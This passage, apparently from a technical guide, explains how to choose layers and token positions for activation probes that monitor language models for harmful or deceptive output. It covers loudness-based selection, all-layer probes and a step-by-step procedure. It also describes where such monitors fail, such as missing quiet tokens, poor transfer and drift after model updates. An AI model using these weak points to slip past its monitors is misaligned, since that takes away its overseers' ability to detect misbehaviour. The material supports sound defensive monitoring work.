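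Researchers can use transfer data to choose the layer as well as to test it. For example, they could train probes on TriviaQA, choose the layer that scores highest on HaluEval, and report that layer's score on PopQA. The third dataset is necessary because the highest of many HaluEval scores overstates how good the chosen layer is. It also gives a first indication of whether a layer that transfers to one new kind of text will transfer to another.

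### J-lens loudness

A sweep over layers and token positions needs labels and many trained probes. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* proposes a shortcut that needs neither. It uses the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly a model is disposed to say words related to a concept, and calls this measure loudness. If V is a set of related tokens and p_J(v | h) is the probability that the lens gives to token v at activation h, then

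loudness(h) = log Σ p_J(v | h), summed over all v in V

The experiments used two models as agents that move through a grid toward a goal. At each step, the model reasons in writing and then chooses up, down, left or right. To label a token in the middle of the reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning off there and forced the model to choose. The probe's task was to predict that choice from the token's activation.

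To build the set V for direction, the researchers started with a few words such as "right". They added tokens with similar spelling or meaning, including translations such as "derecho", and removed some that didn't fit. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this gave 446 tokens. They averaged loudness over all tokens at each layer, chose the loudest layer, and selected the 20 loudest positions in each piece of reasoning at that layer.

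In GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer was 15. To check this choice, the researchers also trained probes at other layers. Accuracy hardly changed from layer 11 to layer 20, with chance at 25%:

| Layer | Linear probe (%) | MLP probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (loudest) | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| 17 (most accurate) | 81.8 | 87.3 |

The label-free choice is thus within two percentage points of the best layer. But the middle of this 24-layer model also lies on the flat stretch, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* reports that loudness didn't clearly improve on picking the middle layer. Leaving out a random fifth of the word list never changed the choice of layer 15, so the choice doesn't depend on a few particular words.

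Position mattered much more than layer. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was 12 to 16 points higher at loud positions than at random ones. In the other model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the advantage reached 25 points. Loud positions also gave better results than sentence-ending punctuation, where some researchers expect information to accumulate.

Accuracy rose with loudness even after the researchers removed all direction words, such as "left", and the two tokens on either side of each. They removed these because the task would be trivial if the loud tokens were simply direction words. Accuracy also rose with loudness when the label came from the grid instead of the model's forced choice. Linear probes that predicted whether the goal was to the left or right were 60% accurate on the quietest tenth of tokens and 91% accurate on the loudest. Loudness for words about the contents of the grid,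 such as walls, didn't predict accuracy on direction, so the measure doesn't just pick out generally informative tokens.

A researcher can use loudness to choose where to apply a probe, but not as a replacement for the probe. When used as a classifier at layer 15, the lens gave the correct direction only 26.6% of the time. Training a linear probe on loud positions instead of random ones raised its accuracy at loud positions from 75.1% to 80.0%, but lowered its accuracy at random positions from 65.5% to 60.9%. A monitor that has to read every token may therefore do better with the probe trained on random positions.

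The method has been tested in only one environment and on only one concept that probes could read well. Results for a second concept, the contents of the grid, were inconclusive because probes could barely decode it at any position. The method may work less well for deception than for direction, because the J-lens shows what a model is disposed to say, and a model that misleads a user may not be disposed to say "lie" or "trick". A monitor that skipped quiet tokens could then miss the relevant ones. The method also ranks positions after the reasoning is complete, so a live monitor would need a fixed loudness cutoff instead.

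### Combining several layers

A monitor can read more than one layer. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer. Their main probe reads the vectors from all layers, joined end to end. They compared it with separate probes at each layer of Qwen3-4B as the model worked on grade-school math problems. The single-layer probes' error was high in early layers, fell through the middle of the model and leveled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The all-layer probe had a lower error than any single-layer probe.

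One possible reason is that averaging several noisy readings reduces the noise. Suppose that each of k layers gives scores whose averages for harmful and harmless cases differ by D standard deviations, and that the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ. The average of the k scores then separates the cases by

D × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With normally distributed scores and D = 2, a probe on one layer detects 37% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. Combining probes on two layers raises this to 69% if their errors are independent, but only to 39% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Neighboring layers share most of their residual stream, so combining layers that are far apart should usually improve detection more.

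An all-layer probe can also subtract one layer's vector from another's. The vector at layer 20 minus the vector at layer 10 is what blocks 11 to 20 added. For example, layer 10 might store the topic t along some direction, and layer 20 might store t + d along the same direction, where d is a sign of deception. A probe on layer 20 alone can't separate t from d, but a probe on both layers can compute (t + d) − t = d.

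However, adding layers also adds weights, which gives a probe more ways to fit quirks of the training data. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, while one on layers 0 to 32 has 135,168. All-layer probes transferred unevenly in the experiments by Merzouk and colleagues. Across three models, probes trained on ordinary questions beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, while probes trained on synthetic counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. The baseline was strict because it always guessed the median of the new dataset, and the probe had never seen that dataset. Without the same tests on single-layer probes, we can't tell whether combining layers helped or hurt transfer.

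Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes to detect harmful exchanges between users and an AI assistant (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). The probes join the activations of all layers and average the scores over a sliding window of tokens. In the finished system, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, but that figure covers both stages, so it doesn't show how much the extra layers contributed.

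Anthropic's researchers chose to monitor all layers, while Google's chose one in the middle, and both companies used their results to build production monitors. Kramár and colleagues say that a limitation of their work is that they didn't compare their probes with all-layer probes.

Probing every layer adds little computation. An all-layer probe on Llama-3.3-70B would have about 655,000 weights and need about 1.3 million operations per token. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the model itself needs about 140 billion, so the probe would add about 0.001%. Storing the training activations is a bigger burden, because 80 layers take up 80 times as much space as one.

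### A procedure for choosing

The following steps require access to the model's activations and some labeled examples. Each step can fail in a recognizable way.

1. State the event. "Deception" is too vague. "The model tells the user that a test passed when the log shows that it failed" is specific enough to label, and it also indicates which tokens matter. If two people often disagree when they label the same conversations, the definition needs more work before any layer can give a reliable signal.

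2. Build held-out distributions. Keep at least two kinds of text out of training, one for choosing the layer and one for the final score. Include harmless text on the same topics. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe flagged a harmless question about a food delivery because it mentioned an "emergency exit". If a probe on averaged layer-0 vectors already does well on a held-out set, word choice is giving the answer away, and the set can't show which layer is better.

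3. Sweep layers and positions together, using the token-combining method of the finished monitor. A best layer that moves when only the random seed changes is a sign of noise. A sudden loss of accuracy between the sweep and the working monitor may come from inconsistent layer numbering, since some software counts from 0 and some from 1. Being off by one layer can matter. Henry found that one layer past a boundary between two peaks in the separation curve, a concept's direction had an average cosine of only 0.83 with the direction just before it.

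4. Choose from a plateau on transfer data. For each layer, compute the detection rate at the intended FPR on every selection set, and keep the lowest. Then pick a layer near the middle of the widest stretch of good scores. If layer 28 detects 95% of cases on familiar text but 22% in long conversations, while layers 18 to 20 detect at least 60% on every set, layer 19 is the safer choice. An isolated peak is a warning sign, and so is an AUROC far below 0.5 on any set, because the probe is then ranking that kind of case backwards.

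5. Compare one layer with several. Give both probes the same training examples and tune the regularization separately for each. Start with two or three layers that lie far apart before trying all of them. If the larger probe wins on familiar text but loses on the selection sets, it has learned quirks of the training data, and the single layer is better.

6. Set the threshold on harmless text from the setting where the monitor will run. Estimating a low FPR takes many examples. If a probe flags none of n harmless cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The attention probe in the Gemini study flagged 0.0% of 812 harmless long prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4%. Kramár and colleagues didn't fix the FPR in advance but minimized a weighted average of errors, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attack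 requests and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. With either method, a high AUROC combined with almost no detections, as on HP-KR, means that the threshold doesn't suit the new text.

7. Retest after each model update. Fine-tuning, a new system prompt or coarser number storage can all shift the activations. Keep a fixed set of labeled cases and run the monitor on it before every release. If the scores of harmful and harmless cases move together, a new threshold may be enough. If they start to overlap, retrain the probe and repeat the sweep, because the best layer may have changed too. A monitor can work without proof that the model uses the feature it reads, but a feature that the model doesn't need may disappear in an update without any visible change in the model's behavior. New labeled examples from actual use help as well. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32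 of them noticeably improved a probe trained on synthetic text.
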